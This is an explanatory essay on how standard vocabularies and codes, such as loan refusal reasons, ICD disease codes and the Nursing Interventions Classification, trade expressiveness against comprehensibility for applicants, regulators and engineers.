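# Shared vocabularies for explaining AI decisions to citizens, regulators and engineers

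## What a shared vocabulary does and what it leaves out

A shared vocabulary is a fixed set of terms, codes or fields that several groups use to describe the same decisions. Doctors record causes of death with disease codes, and US lenders pick from standard phrases when they tell applicants why their credit was refused. Such lists are much older than machine learning. They matter more now that software makes or prepares many of the decisions, because the recorded reason may be the only information shared by the person who receives a decision, the official who supervises it and the engineer who built the software.

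Suppose a woman applies for a $12,000 loan to replace a van, and the bank turns her down because its model scores her below the cut-off. To decide what to do next, she needs to know whether the bank holds a wrong figure that she can contest or a correct one that she could change before applying again. The regulator's analysts want to compare her refusal with thousands of others to see, for instance, whether one lender rejects far more people over unproven income than its competitors do. The bank's engineer wants to reproduce the output, which requires the exact inputs, the version of the model and the cut-off on that day.

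A record of hundreds of numbers and a version label would suit the engineer but not help the applicant. A good letter would help her, but the analysts would have thousands of letters to read. Using one description for all of them means trading expressiveness against comprehensibility. Expressiveness is how many differences between decisions people can record with the vocabulary, and comprehensibility is how well a given reader can use a description to answer questions about the decision. A longer list of terms increases expressiveness but gives everyone more to learn.

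Linguists study the same tension in ordinary words. *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026) starts from the view that languages evolve under competing pressures to be accurate and to be simple enough to keep mental effort low. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes the two extremes. A language could have one word that covers all meanings, which would be simple but useless, or a separate word for each meaning, which would be useful but far from simple. Natural languages settle somewhere in between through long use. A list of refusal reasons usually hasn't been shaped this way. A committee or a lender writes it, and it may not balance accuracy and simplicity well.

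### From free text to formal rules

A bank can write down the same refusal more or less strictly. The wording below is invented.

| Form | How the refusal might read |
|---|---|
| Free text | "You went freelance in March, and the two months of invoices you sent us don't tell us enough about what you earn." |
| Controlled natural language | "The applicant proves income for 2 months. The bank requires proof for 12 months." |
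| Coded list | "R2: income not verified" |
| Formal rule | if months_of_income_proved < 12 then refuse |

The loan officer can mention anything in free text, including circumstances nobody foresaw. But two officers will describe the same case in different words, and no one can count the letters without first reading and sorting them.

A controlled natural language is a version of one natural language whose designers limit the words, grammar or permitted meanings but keep enough of the original that a speaker still largely understands the text. Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, collected 100 that derive from English, the earliest from 1930. They range from loose to strict. Basic English allows 850 root words and almost any subject, though Claude Shannon noted in the *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that passages expand when translated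 into it. US air traffic controllers have more than 300 fixed sentence patterns and go back to full English where no pattern fits. Attempto Controlled English is so strict that software turns every sentence into a formula of logic. Somebody also has to enforce the restrictions. The machinery maker Caterpillar introduced a controlled English for its service manuals in 1971 and dropped it in 1982, partly because it could not make its writers keep to the rules.

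A coded list goes further, since it standardises names and has no grammar. Kuhn uses this difference to separate controlled vocabularies from controlled languages. The analysts gain most from the list, because they can count R2 across lenders, years and even languages. The clerk who fills in the form can no longer say how one reason relates to another, as in "R2, but only because of R5".

Formal rules define the logic as well as the names, so an engineer can run them and get the same answer every time. Governments have begun to write some law this way. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), France's tax authorities have put parts of the tax code into a programming language called Catala, and since 2018 new Danish laws have had to be "digital-ready". The same source describes executable decision tables for business rules. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic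 legal principles* (2025) explains that formal languages are attractive because natural language tolerates ambiguity and gaps that a program cannot, but warns that writing law in them brings many new problems. An obvious one for the loan applicant is that she probably cannot read it. She would also learn nothing from a printout of a credit model's thousands of learned weights, even though they are as exact as any rule.

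There is some evidence for the trade-off. Kuhn rated each of the 100 languages on five-step scales running between ordinary English and propositional logic. The more expressive languages tended to be less simple (a rank correlation of −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering) and less precise (−0.66). The more precise ones also tended to read less like English (−0.67). But these are one author's ratings, "expressive" refers to logical constructions such as negation and general rules, and "simple" means that an exact description of the language takes few pages. The figures show a constraint on designers, but they don't measure whether a citizen would understand the result.

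### Merged reasons and unreadable codes

Coding gives each case one code, which many different cases share, so a reader cannot recover the case from the code. *Controlled Natural Languages for Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Chomicz, Müller-Lerwe and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the car industry. To make safety engineers' hazard records consistent, the team sorted the existing terms into sets of equivalents and kept one term from each set. "Child" and "non-motorist" went into the same set, because the engineers were supposed to separate people in vehicles from people outside them and to ignore age. That may be right for rating a hazard, but an analyst who later wants to know how many hazards involved children cannot find out from the standardised terms. The engineers would hardly have noticed a loss, since 51.9% of the existing hazard descriptions already complied with the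 team's earlier controlled language, and experts could rephrase the rest without, in their judgement, changing the meaning.

Entropy puts a number on the loss. It is the average information that a code carries, in bits, and Shannon's formula for it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of cases that receive code i. Entropy is zero when every case gets the same code. It reaches its maximum, log₂ n for a list of n codes, when all of them occur equally often.

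Suppose a lender has eight equally likely reasons for refusal. The entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the reason. The lender then merges the reasons in pairs, so that "income too low" and "income not verified", for example, both become "income". There are now four equally likely codes, and the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The code does not show which of the two reasons in the pair applied. Identifying it takes the remaining 1 bit, which Shannon calls the conditional entropy of the reason given the code.

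That one bit may be what matters most to the applicant. If her income is too low, she needs a smaller loan or better-paid work, and if it is unverified, she needs to find some invoices. An analyst who counts refusals over income loses nothing when the two reasons are merged. Entropy doesn't capture this difference, because merging two near-synonyms would also lose one bit. A designer can use it to work out how much information a shorter list discards, but not whether anyone will miss that information.

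The calculation also assumes a reader who knows what the codes mean. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption. In Shannon's theory an encrypted message holds as much information as the plain text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu and colleagues instead measure what a particular reader can extract. Write V for the set of methods of prediction open to that reader, Y for what the reader wants to know and X for the message. The usable information is then

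I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

or the reader's uncertainty without the message minus the uncertainty with it. For someone who cannot decrypt, the two terms are practically equal and the difference is about zero.

If a refusal letter contains only the code "C3", an applicant without the codebook learns nothing about which of eight equally likely reasons applied. With the codebook, she gains 2 bits of information, which narrows the eight reasons to two. She would need a third bit to tell those two apart, and she cannot get it from the code, however well the bank explains it. By the data processing inequality, no processing of a message can add Shannon information about its subject. A codebook or plain-language translation can therefore make an unreadable code fully readable, but separating reasons that the code has merged requires the original record.

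Real applicants know more than this, so *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) measures what an explanation adds to what the user already knows. A stranger may learn a good deal about the case from the code "income", but it may add nothing for the woman who knows that she sent two months of invoices.

### Would two coders choose the same code?

High entropy does not make a list good. If clerks drew their codes out of a hat, every code would turn up about equally often and the entropy would be close to its maximum. The usual test is inter-coder agreement: two people code the same cases independently, and someone counts how often they match. Some matches will be luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the general form as

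κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e the share to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Cohen's version takes p_e from the coders' own habits, as *Beyond kappa* explains: for each code, multiply the share of cases to which the first coder gave it by the second coder's share, then add up the products.

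In this example, two pairs of coders each label 100 cases as A or B. In the first pair, both coders use each label for 50 cases. In the second, both use A for 90 cases and B for 10.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose A | 40 | 82 |
| Both chose B | 40 | 2 |
| They disagreed | 20 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
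| Kappa | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.02 / 0.18 ≈ 0.11 |

The second pair agrees more often but scores far lower. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to cases that fall mostly under one code, either because they are alike or because a coder favours that code. Opinions differ on whether this is a flaw in kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that the coders' own frequencies are the wrong basis for estimating chance agreement. If one assumes instead, for example, that each coder tosses a fair coin, chance agreement is 0.50 and the second pair's score rises from 0.11 to 0.68.

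Still, the low kappa reflects real disagreement about code B. The first coder in that pair used it ten times, and the second agreed in only two of those cases. If B marks the rare event a regulator most wants to find, the list has failed at its main purpose even though the coders agreed in 84% of cases overall. A kappa is hard to interpret without the frequencies of the codes, as is a percentage without a kappa.

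Measuring agreement also gives designers a reason to keep lists short, because merging two codes removes every dispute between them, which can raise the percentage of matches and never lower it. High agreement doesn't show that the codes are accurate, since two clerks who follow the same mistaken manual will choose the same wrong codes.

### The people who write the categories

In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems and their effects, Bowker and Star (1999) say that an ideal system applies consistent principles, has categories that do not overlap, and covers everything in its field. They add that no working system they have examined meets these requirements, and they doubt any could. People disagree about the principles or mix several of them, some objects fit two categories, and an anomaly may be too difficult to add to the records.

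Anomalies that fit no specific code go into a residual category such as "other". Star traced her fascination with the subject to a childhood in Rhode Island, where children asked each newcomer "what are you?" and expected some mixture of Italian, French or Portuguese. The answer "half Jewish, one quarter Scottish and one quarter English" drew puzzled looks. A residual category makes a list formally complete, but the codes convey less information as it grows. If four codes, including "other", are used equally, the entropy is 2 bits. If "other" takes 70% of the cases and the three specific codes share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. The people under "other" also drop out of any comparison, because all they have in common is that the list had no specific code for them.

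One explanation for why shared lists work is the boundary object, a concept that Bowker and Star take from a 1989 paper by Star and James Griesemer on cooperation between scientific disciplines. A boundary object is used by several communities, meets the information needs of each, and keeps a recognisable identity as it passes between them. It is loosely defined in common use and tightly defined in each local use. "Income not verified" can work like this. In the bank's database it might mean fewer than twelve months of documents, in the regulator's statistics it is one column, and to the applicant it means roughly that the bank did not believe her. They can all use the phrase to deal with one another without settling on a single meaning. Because the phrase is loosely defined, they can also assume that they agree when they do not, for example if the regulator compares two banks that require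 different numbers of months.

Bowker and Star also claim that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They think this is inescapable and not bad in itself, but always an ethical choice. One of their examples is the US government's 1997 decision to let people mark more than one race in official statistics, including the census. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington over the issue. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the option because they expected it to blur distinctions that policy depended on, so either form of the question favored one side's view over the other's.

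Part of the claim is true nearly by definition, since a many-to-one mapping drops distinctions that someone may have wanted. The claim that dropping them regularly favours one party over another is much stronger, and it needs evidence from the particular list. Bowker and Star give the victory of VHS over Betamax video cassettes as an example of a choice that looks ethically neutral, then argue that such long-term collective choices also carry moral weight. They may be right, but a claim that covers both video cassettes and racial quotas is of little help in telling a harmful list from a merely imperfect one.

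### Terms for explaining a model

A lender can ask a human loan officer for the reason for a decision before coding it, but someone has to work out why a machine-learned model produced its output. Researchers use several kinds of explanation. A feature attribution gives each input a share of responsibility for the output. For example, the applicant's debts might account for most of her low score and her short work history for a little of it. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if she had owed $3,000 less. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did with a particular input, and even a clear, courteous explanation can be unfaithful.

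*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. For "sufficiency", a tester keeps only the inputs named in the explanation and checks whether the model's score holds up. For "comprehensiveness", the tester removes those inputs and checks whether the score falls sharply. Suppose an applicant has missed payments and a debt in collection, either of which alone would make the model refuse. An explanation that names only the missed payments passes the sufficiency test, because they are enough for a refusal, but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the model would still refuse without them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts come from choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, and that an auditor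 has to justify those choices by what the explanation is for.

The field that produces these explanations has no settled vocabulary. Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, looked for common definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "interpretability" in ethics guidelines, law and technical standards, and found none. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still describes the use of "explainability" and "interpretability" as inconsistent, with some researchers distinguishing them and others treating them as synonyms. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), practitioners were also divided, with 7 of 15 considering the two terms interchangeable.

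*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve, while 77% proposed a new method. The percentages are approximate, since the team checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Feature attribution was their most popular kind of method, and they named 16 different techniques within it. Only 8.8% mentioned regulatory compliance as a purpose of their explanations, and 44.1% cited difficulty explaining the results to end users as a problem they had encountered.

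## How diseases are coded: the International Classification of Diseases

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), maintained by the World Health Organization (WHO), is the main international list of codes for diseases, injuries and causes of death. The same codes are used for national statistics, hospital payments and medical research. WHO released the tenth revision, ICD-10, in 1990, and *ICD-11 and diabetes* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than twenty countries have since written their own versions. The eleventh revision, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022, but hospitals are slow to switch. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 132 countries at various stages of introducing it, and Australia and South Korea are aiming for 2031.

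### From the ward to the database

An invented patient, a woman of 79, trips over a loose rug at home and breaks her right hip. She lies on the floor for three hours before a neighbour finds her. Surgeons repair the hip, and nine days later she goes home with a walking frame, afraid of falling again.

The hospital's notes already leave some of this out. They record a "closed transverse intertrochanteric fracture of the right hip", meaning the bone broke straight across near the top of the thigh and did not pierce the skin. They mention the rug because a doctor asked how she fell, but they may not mention her fear of falling.

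A coder then reads the notes and picks the codes. Hospitals in Alberta employ nationally certified coders, who can enter up to 25 diagnoses per stay (Eastwood, Southern and colleagues, 2022, *Field testing a new ICD coding system*). In Scandinavia, junior doctors commonly do the work, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*. Neither group can code what the notes omit. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* lists ambiguous terms, inconsistent phrasing and incomplete information among the usual difficulties.

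In WHO's version of ICD-10, the fracture is coded as S72.1 and the fall as W01, which covers slipping, tripping and stumbling, with an extra digit for "home". These codes leave out the rug and the side of the body, although some national versions record the side. They also leave out the three hours on the floor, unless that time caused harm that a doctor diagnosed.

The coder also has to name one main condition, which is easy for a broken hip but harder if the woman also arrived with pneumonia and the ward treated both. Under the ICD-11 rules, which Barke, Korwisi and colleagues (2021) reprint in *Classification of chronic pain for the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11)*, the coder selects the condition for which she received care. If the documents do not make that clear, the coder selects the one listed first. The order in which a discharge letter lists the two conditions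 can therefore decide whether her stay counts as an injury or an infection.

Statisticians then group the codes. A national table may have a single row for fractures of the thigh bone, so readers can't tell her fall from a skier's, and a table of main conditions leaves out her pneumonia. Medicare, the US public insurer for people over 65, sorts hospital stays into "diagnosis related groups" and pays a set rate for each. The rate is normally the same whether she stayed five days or nine. Scandinavian hospitals also get part of their funding based on the codes they report.

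The codes also go into her own record. WHO has structured ICD-11 for use in the International Patient Summary, a short standard record that health systems can exchange. A doctor who opens the summary two years later sees the diagnosis without the reasoning behind it. ICD-11 does have qualifiers for conditions that a doctor suspected, thought probable or ruled out, so a coder can record some of the doctor's uncertainty.

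### Codes that combine

ICD-11 can keep much of the detail that ICD-10 discards, because coders can combine its codes, a technique called postcoordination. A stem code names a condition or an event and can stand alone. An extension code adds a detail, such as the side of the body, and has to follow a stem code. Coders join stem codes with a slash, attach extension codes with an ampersand, and call the result a cluster. The fall over the rug is a worked example in Mabon, Steinum and Chute's *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11* (2022), with this cluster:

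NC72.30&XK9K&XJ5V7&XJ44E/PA60&XE3WK&XE266

| Code | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NC72.30 | Stem | Intertrochanteric fracture of femur |
| XK9K | Extension | Right |
| XJ5V7 | Extension | Transverse fracture |
| XJ44E | Extension | Closed fracture |
| PA60 | Stem | Unintentional fall on the same level or from less than 1 metre |
| XE3WK | Extension | Rug, mat, loose carpet |
| XE266 | Extension | Home |

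With clusters like this, a safety agency could count hips broken in falls on loose rugs. Clusters also reduce the number of codes needed, since a single code for "right" serves every paired body part. But even these seven codes don't record that she tripped, because PA60 covers any low fall. W01 in ICD-10 narrowed the cause to slipping, tripping or stumbling.

Diabetes shows why the extra detail can matter. ICD-10 has five main types of diabetes, and inherited forms caused by a fault in a single gene fall into a residual category, "other specified diabetes". Patients with one of these forms respond unusually well to sulfonylureas, a group of drugs, while patients with another rarely need drugs at all. ICD-11 has a permanent identifier for each form, but most of these identifiers sit below what its designers call the shoreline. Hospitals can store them, but official statistics receive only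 the broader code above. Zhou and colleagues warn that ordinary claims data may not contain them either.

The freedom to combine codes also lets coders record the same disease in different ways. Mabon and colleagues describe two ways to code diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. A coder can pick the specific code for it and add type 2 diabetes (9B71.0Z/5A11), which is correct, or start from "retinopathy, unspecified" and add the same diabetes code (9B71.Z/5A11). WHO's software has rules that block many such duplicates, but in 2022 they did not block this one. An analyst who searched only for the specific code would have missed every patient whose coder used the unspecified one.

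Coders are less likely to agree on a longer cluster because they have to agree on every code in it, as *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* notes for a different medical terminology. If two coders agree on each code 95% of the time, independently of the other codes, they will produce the same seven-code cluster in only 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of cases. Small errors are also hard to spot. In a table by Zhou and colleagues, for example, the cluster for an eye complication of type 1 diabetes ends in 5A11, the code for type 2.

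Coders can add detail only if someone has recorded it. *Coding Diagnoses from the Electronic Death Certificate*, an exploratory study from Germany, examined 433 diagnosis texts. ICD-11 required an underlying cause or similar information for 83 of them, but 77 of those 83 did not contain it. Coders could sometimes find the cause elsewhere on the certificate, but not for 44.8% of the affected entries. Tumours will need combined codes particularly often. *Improvements in Neoplasm Classification in the International Classification of Diseases, Eleventh Revision* found that 60.5% of the tumour codes in China's version of ICD-10 can be translated into ICD-11 only by combining codes (postcoordination), mostly to specify the part of the body.

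### What happened when coders tried it

ICD-10 had no systematic codes for chronic pain, and many health systems refer patients to specialist pain programmes only if they have a suitable code. A task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain therefore wrote a new set of diagnoses, which WHO included in ICD-11.

In a 2017 field test reported by Barke and colleagues, 177 clinicians from 35 countries took about 15 minutes of training, then looked up codes for 18 named pain conditions in both ICD-10 and ICD-11. This produced 2,576 coded lines. The clinicians chose the correct code 63.3% of the time with ICD-11 and 42.1% with ICD-10.

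Nearly all of that gain came from the nine conditions, out of 18, that had no ICD-10 code of their own. For these, clinicians had to combine a general pain code with one for the cause, and most failed to. Of the other nine, six showed no difference between the revisions. ICD-11 did better on fibromyalgia, and ICD-10 did better on back pain and tension headache. The test is good evidence that the new codes filled a gap, but not that ICD-11 is easier to use in general. Many of the participants also came to the test through the association that had written the diagnoses.

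The same clinicians used ICD-11 to code case descriptions of about 78 words each and got 83.9% of the pain diagnoses right. They didn't always notice their mistakes. For chronic migraine, only 51.2% found the correct code, though 97.6% reported no difficulty.

China ran a much larger pilot, in which 56 hospitals coded 3.7 million diagnoses over two months. The accuracy figures in *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) come from an exam that coders sat after a two-day online course. The team analysed answers to 25 short cases from one randomly chosen coder at each of 58 hospitals. The coders got 82.9% of the cases fully correct, or 92.2% if only one stem code had to be right. Agreement between coders was 0.792 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number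 of coders.

Much of the error came from clusters, which are combinations of codes. Accuracy was 91.4% and alpha 0.852 in the seven cases that needed no cluster, compared with 79.1% and 0.761 in the other 18. Hearing loss caused by the antibiotic gentamicin required one code for the harm, others for the drug and another for how the harm came about, and only 51.7% of the coders coded it correctly. When coders got a cluster wrong, they had usually left something out.

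ICD-11 did worse than ICD-10 in other tests. In Lee and Kim's *Impact of the ICD-11 on the accuracy of clinical coding in Korea* (2023), 27 skilled coders were 71.6% accurate on single diagnoses with ICD-11 and 80.2% accurate with the Korean version of ICD-10. In *Reliability, usability and applicability of the ICD-11 beta draft* (2019), 23 German physicians coded 210 real cases of hand injury and disease, and their reliability (alpha) was 0.67 with ICD-11 and 0.71 with ICD-10. Familiarity probably helped ICD-10 in both tests, and the Germans were using a draft of ICD-11. These factors less easily explain the results of a later Korean trial, cited by Zhou and colleagues, in which coders agreed on only 34.2% of ICD-11 codes, and on 22.9% where the diagnosis required a combination of codes.

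### Short cases and real charts

A short case leaves out most of a coder's job. Someone has already removed the facts that don't matter, and the examiners have agreed on a right answer. With a real chart, the coder has to find the diagnoses among test results and contradictory notes, then decide how many to record. This may make a large difference. Lee and Kim's coders agreed on 64.2% of single diagnoses in ICD-11, but on only 15.3% of whole cases. With the older list, agreement fell from 72.1% to 26.6%. The choice of cases may have contributed to these drops. Zhang and colleagues caution that accuracy on real charts could differ from their exam results.

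In the Canadian test, Eastwood and colleagues drew 2,896 inpatient records from three Calgary hospitals that had already coded them in Canada's version of ICD-10. Six professional coders, after 20 hours of classes and 40 hours of practice, recoded them in ICD-11 without seeing the old codes. For the 2,018 main conditions compared, the two sets of codes matched at least partly in 86.3% of cases, but only 69.5% were complete matches. A stone in the ureter, for example, counted as a partial match for a stone in the kidney. A match does not prove that the code is correct.

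After two coders had done 40 charts, their agreement on the main condition, measured by kappa, was 0.50. The team discussed the disagreements, brought in experts and trained the coders further, and after 60 charts kappa was 0.88. Both figures are for the broad parent code, which treats all heart attacks as the same. Over nine months, the average coding time fell from 23.6 minutes per chart to 9.9, compared with the usual 15 to 20 for ICD-10 in Calgary. Practice must explain some of the drop, but the coders had also started with the hospital whose patients stayed longest.

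Coding real charts revealed omissions that an exam could hardly have shown. Nurses had separately checked the records for harm from medical care. At the first hospital, the coders recorded such harm in only 31.3% of the cases where the nurses had found it. The two groups had no common definition of each harm, which may account for part of the gap. Chile's 2025 pilot on 457 hospital discharges, which Zhou and colleagues also cite, found only 33 errors in the main diagnosis, and 97% of them were clusters with missing parts.

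There also isn't always a right answer to check a code against, so checking a hospital's codes means, to some extent, comparing one judgement with another. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* examined codes that clinicians had assigned in four Tasmanian emergency departments. Raters considered 66.8% of the codes accurate and only 4.3% plainly incorrect, with the rest in between. Agreement between the raters on accuracy was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52.

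### When a code has a price

This room for judgement matters more when one code pays better than another. Upcoding means shifting a patient into a category that pays more. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, looked for upcoding among Medicare patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections, which doctors often find hard to tell apart. Medicare paid about $2,000 more for the other respiratory infections.

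Silverman and Skinner tracked the share of these patients whom hospitals put into the most expensive group. Between 1989 and 1996, it rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed not-for-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit status. A real change in the illness should have affected all three kinds of hospital similarly, and the share fell significantly after 1996 in response to lawsuits and bad publicity. This pattern suggests upcoding, though it does not show which particular codes were false. Ownership was not the only factor, because not-for-profit hospitals in areas with many for-profit ones upcoded almost as much as the for-profit hospitals. Anyone who used the same codes to track lung disease in those years would have seen a rise in serious infections that was at least partly due to billing practices.

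Upcoding could bring in enough money to affect who ran a hospital. *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* (Dafny and Dranove, 2006) studies a 1988 change in Medicare's rules that let hospitals raise their operating margins by five percentage points or more through upcoding alone. Hospitals that had left more of this money unclaimed were more likely to replace their managers with a new for-profit management team.

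Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, extends the incentive beyond hospital stays. Medicare pays the insurer a regular sum for each member, which rises with a risk score based on the member's recorded diagnoses. An additional diagnosis can therefore raise the payment even if it leads to no treatment. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the annual report of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, projects that in 2026 members' risk scores will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. MedPAC calls this coding intensity. The law requires the government to reduce the scores by at least 5.9%, and it has never reduced them by more. That leaves them about 4% higher, at a cost of $22 billion.

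The gap was wider in 2024, at about 14%. MedPAC attributes the decline mainly to a new formula for the risk score, designed to reduce the effect of coding differences on payment. This result is useful to designers of coding schemes because the payer reduced the problem without having to decide which individual codes were wrong. Insurers still vary widely. In 2024, eight had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare, while 16% of members belonged to plans whose coding intensity was lower than the government's reduction, so the reduction took more from those plans than their coding had added.

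Insurers dispute the estimates. Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which defends the private plans, accuses MedPAC of overstating coding intensity and cites a report that a new method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024, although the programme had not changed. Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* adds that leaders of the agency that runs Medicare released different estimates of coding patterns earlier in 2026. The objection about the new method concerns total overpayment, which MedPAC attributes mostly to plans attracting people who cost less than their scores predict, and less to coding.

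Even a correct estimate of coding intensity would not measure fraud. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to list every condition, so some of the difference is true diagnoses that they never recorded. MedPAC acknowledges this and says that the causes often can't be separated using the data. It argues that Medicare overpays whatever the cause, because Medicare bases its rates on the sparser coding in the traditional programme. But it matters a good deal to patients whether the extra diagnoses in their records are real.

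### What the patient can read

The woman with the broken hip may find "intertrochanteric fracture of femur" in her record and, if she once had breast cancer, "personal history of malignant neoplasm of breast". According to UN ESCAP (2022), the United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific, ICD-11 "improves the clarity of terms for the general public". The field tests cannot confirm that, because they measured whether clinicians and professional coders could find a code, not whether patients could understand one.

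A consumer health vocabulary is meant to help with this by linking everyday words to clinical terms, for example "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction". Software can use the links to show a familiar phrase next to a code, or to turn a patient's search into terms that a medical database contains. The second use is harder. "Broken hip" is a fair translation of the woman's fracture code, but it also covers breaks in other parts of the hip, so a program that starts from her words has to guess which code she means. ICD-11's own search tool handles over 1.6 million terms, including many synonyms, and helps coders find the code for a doctor's phrase. A familiar synonym such as "broken hip" still does not tell the patient why the hospital chose that code as the main reason for her stay.

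Ordinary words can be among the most misleading. ICD-11 code 5A24 is "uncontrolled or unstable diabetes mellitus", which WHO defines as diabetes that is particularly hard to control, with frequent and extreme swings in blood sugar. A patient could easily take "uncontrolled" to mean that she has failed to look after herself, and replacing "diabetes mellitus" with "diabetes" would not correct that impression.

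## How nurses coded their own work: the Nursing Interventions Classification

The disease codes for the woman with the broken hip record why she was in hospital, but not what the nurses did for her. Over nine days they might have helped her to the bathroom, taught her to use the walking frame and calmed her when she was afraid of falling again. Hospitals traditionally kept little trace of such work. Accountants often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room, and one nurse protested to Bowker and Star, "I am not a bed!" According to a 1990 textbook on medical records cited in *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, some hospitals took the nurses' notes out of the file after discharge, stored them somewhere less accessible, and destroyed them once the time limit for lawsuits had passed.

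The Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) is a list of the treatments nurses carry out. Nursing researchers at the University of Iowa, led by McCloskey and Bulechek, began it in 1987 so that hospitals could record this work, study it and eventually pay for it. *Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC)* (McCloskey and Bulechek, 1995) points out that the United States had about 2.2 million registered nurses, yet nobody could show from the records what they did or whether it helped. The team surveyed experts, held focus groups and used statistics to group similar treatments. It published 336 interventions in 1992. The eighth edition (2024) has 614, sorted into 30 classes and seven domains, according to the University of Iowa College of Nursing's *NIC Overview*.

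### One entry and one care plan

Each intervention has a code, a label, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. The entry for preventing falls appears in full in a lecture by one of the list's editors, Butcher (2017), in *Integrating the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) into Education and Practice*. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
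|---|---|
| Code and label | 6490, Fall Prevention |
| Definition | Taking special precautions with a patient at risk of injury from falling |
| Activities (4 of more than 60) | Monitor gait, balance and fatigue when the patient walks; lock the wheels of the bed during transfers; teach the patient how to fall with less injury; suggest changes to the home |

NIC assigns a code to each intervention rather than each activity. A nurse who advises the woman to get rid of her loose rug records 6490, and so does a nurse who fastens the latches on a baby's incubator. NIC also lists each intervention's estimated time, in one of five bands from "15 minutes or less" to "more than 1 hour", and the minimum training required, of which the lowest level is nursing assistant.

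*Standardisation of work* (Ellingsen, Monteiro and Munkvold, 2007) is an observational study of nurses using NIC on a Norwegian psychiatric ward for patients over 65. The ward had added NIC to its electronic records in 2005. The nurse first picked a nursing diagnosis from a separate list of 167, then one or more of the 514 interventions NIC contained at the time, and finally typed instructions in plain text. One patient shouted out of anxiety after a stroke. Her plan contained the diagnosis "anxiety", the intervention "reducing anxiety" and the instructions "talk to" and "inform".

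The nurse then realized that the same advice also belonged under another of the patient's problems, her inability to notice things on her left side. The nurse entered it there too, reworded as "explain what is going on", so that colleagues would see it in both places. A count of the written instructions would therefore have been higher than the number the nurse had in mind.

### Comparability, visibility and control

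Bowker and Star, who attended the Iowa team's meetings, describe three aims for a list like this. Comparability means a code refers to the same thing at every site. If "injection" means a needle in one country and a suppository in another, a worldwide count of injections is useless. Visibility means previously unnoticed work appears in the records. Control means the people doing the work keep some discretion over how they do it and what they write down.

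NIC's entry for humour shows how these aims conflict. In this intervention, the nurse helps the patient see what is funny, for example to relieve tension or cope with painful feelings. Its 15 activities include finding out what kind of humour the patient enjoys and what time of day she is most receptive. But a good nurse jokes while doing something else, such as changing a dressing, so it is hard to say when the intervention starts or ends. It is also hard to say whether sarcasm counts.

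Suppose several hospitals want to compare how much humour their nurses provide. If they counted only episodes that follow a strict set of standard steps, the work would be visible and comparable, but nurses would have to follow those steps when they joked. If they let each nurse decide what counts, nurses would keep control and humour would still appear in the records, but 40 entries at one hospital might represent less humour than ten at another. If they dropped humour from the list, the remaining figures would stay comparable and nurses could joke as they liked, but the records would no longer show this part of their work.

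The strength of this tendency depends on the task. Giving a painkiller into the space around the spinal cord, another NIC intervention, hardly raises the problem, because everyone can agree on whether it happened and few nurses would want to improvise. Some members of the Iowa team thought the early list was strong on complex physical care but underdeveloped in community and psychological nursing. This is roughly what one would expect if the trade-off is worst for tasks without clear boundaries.

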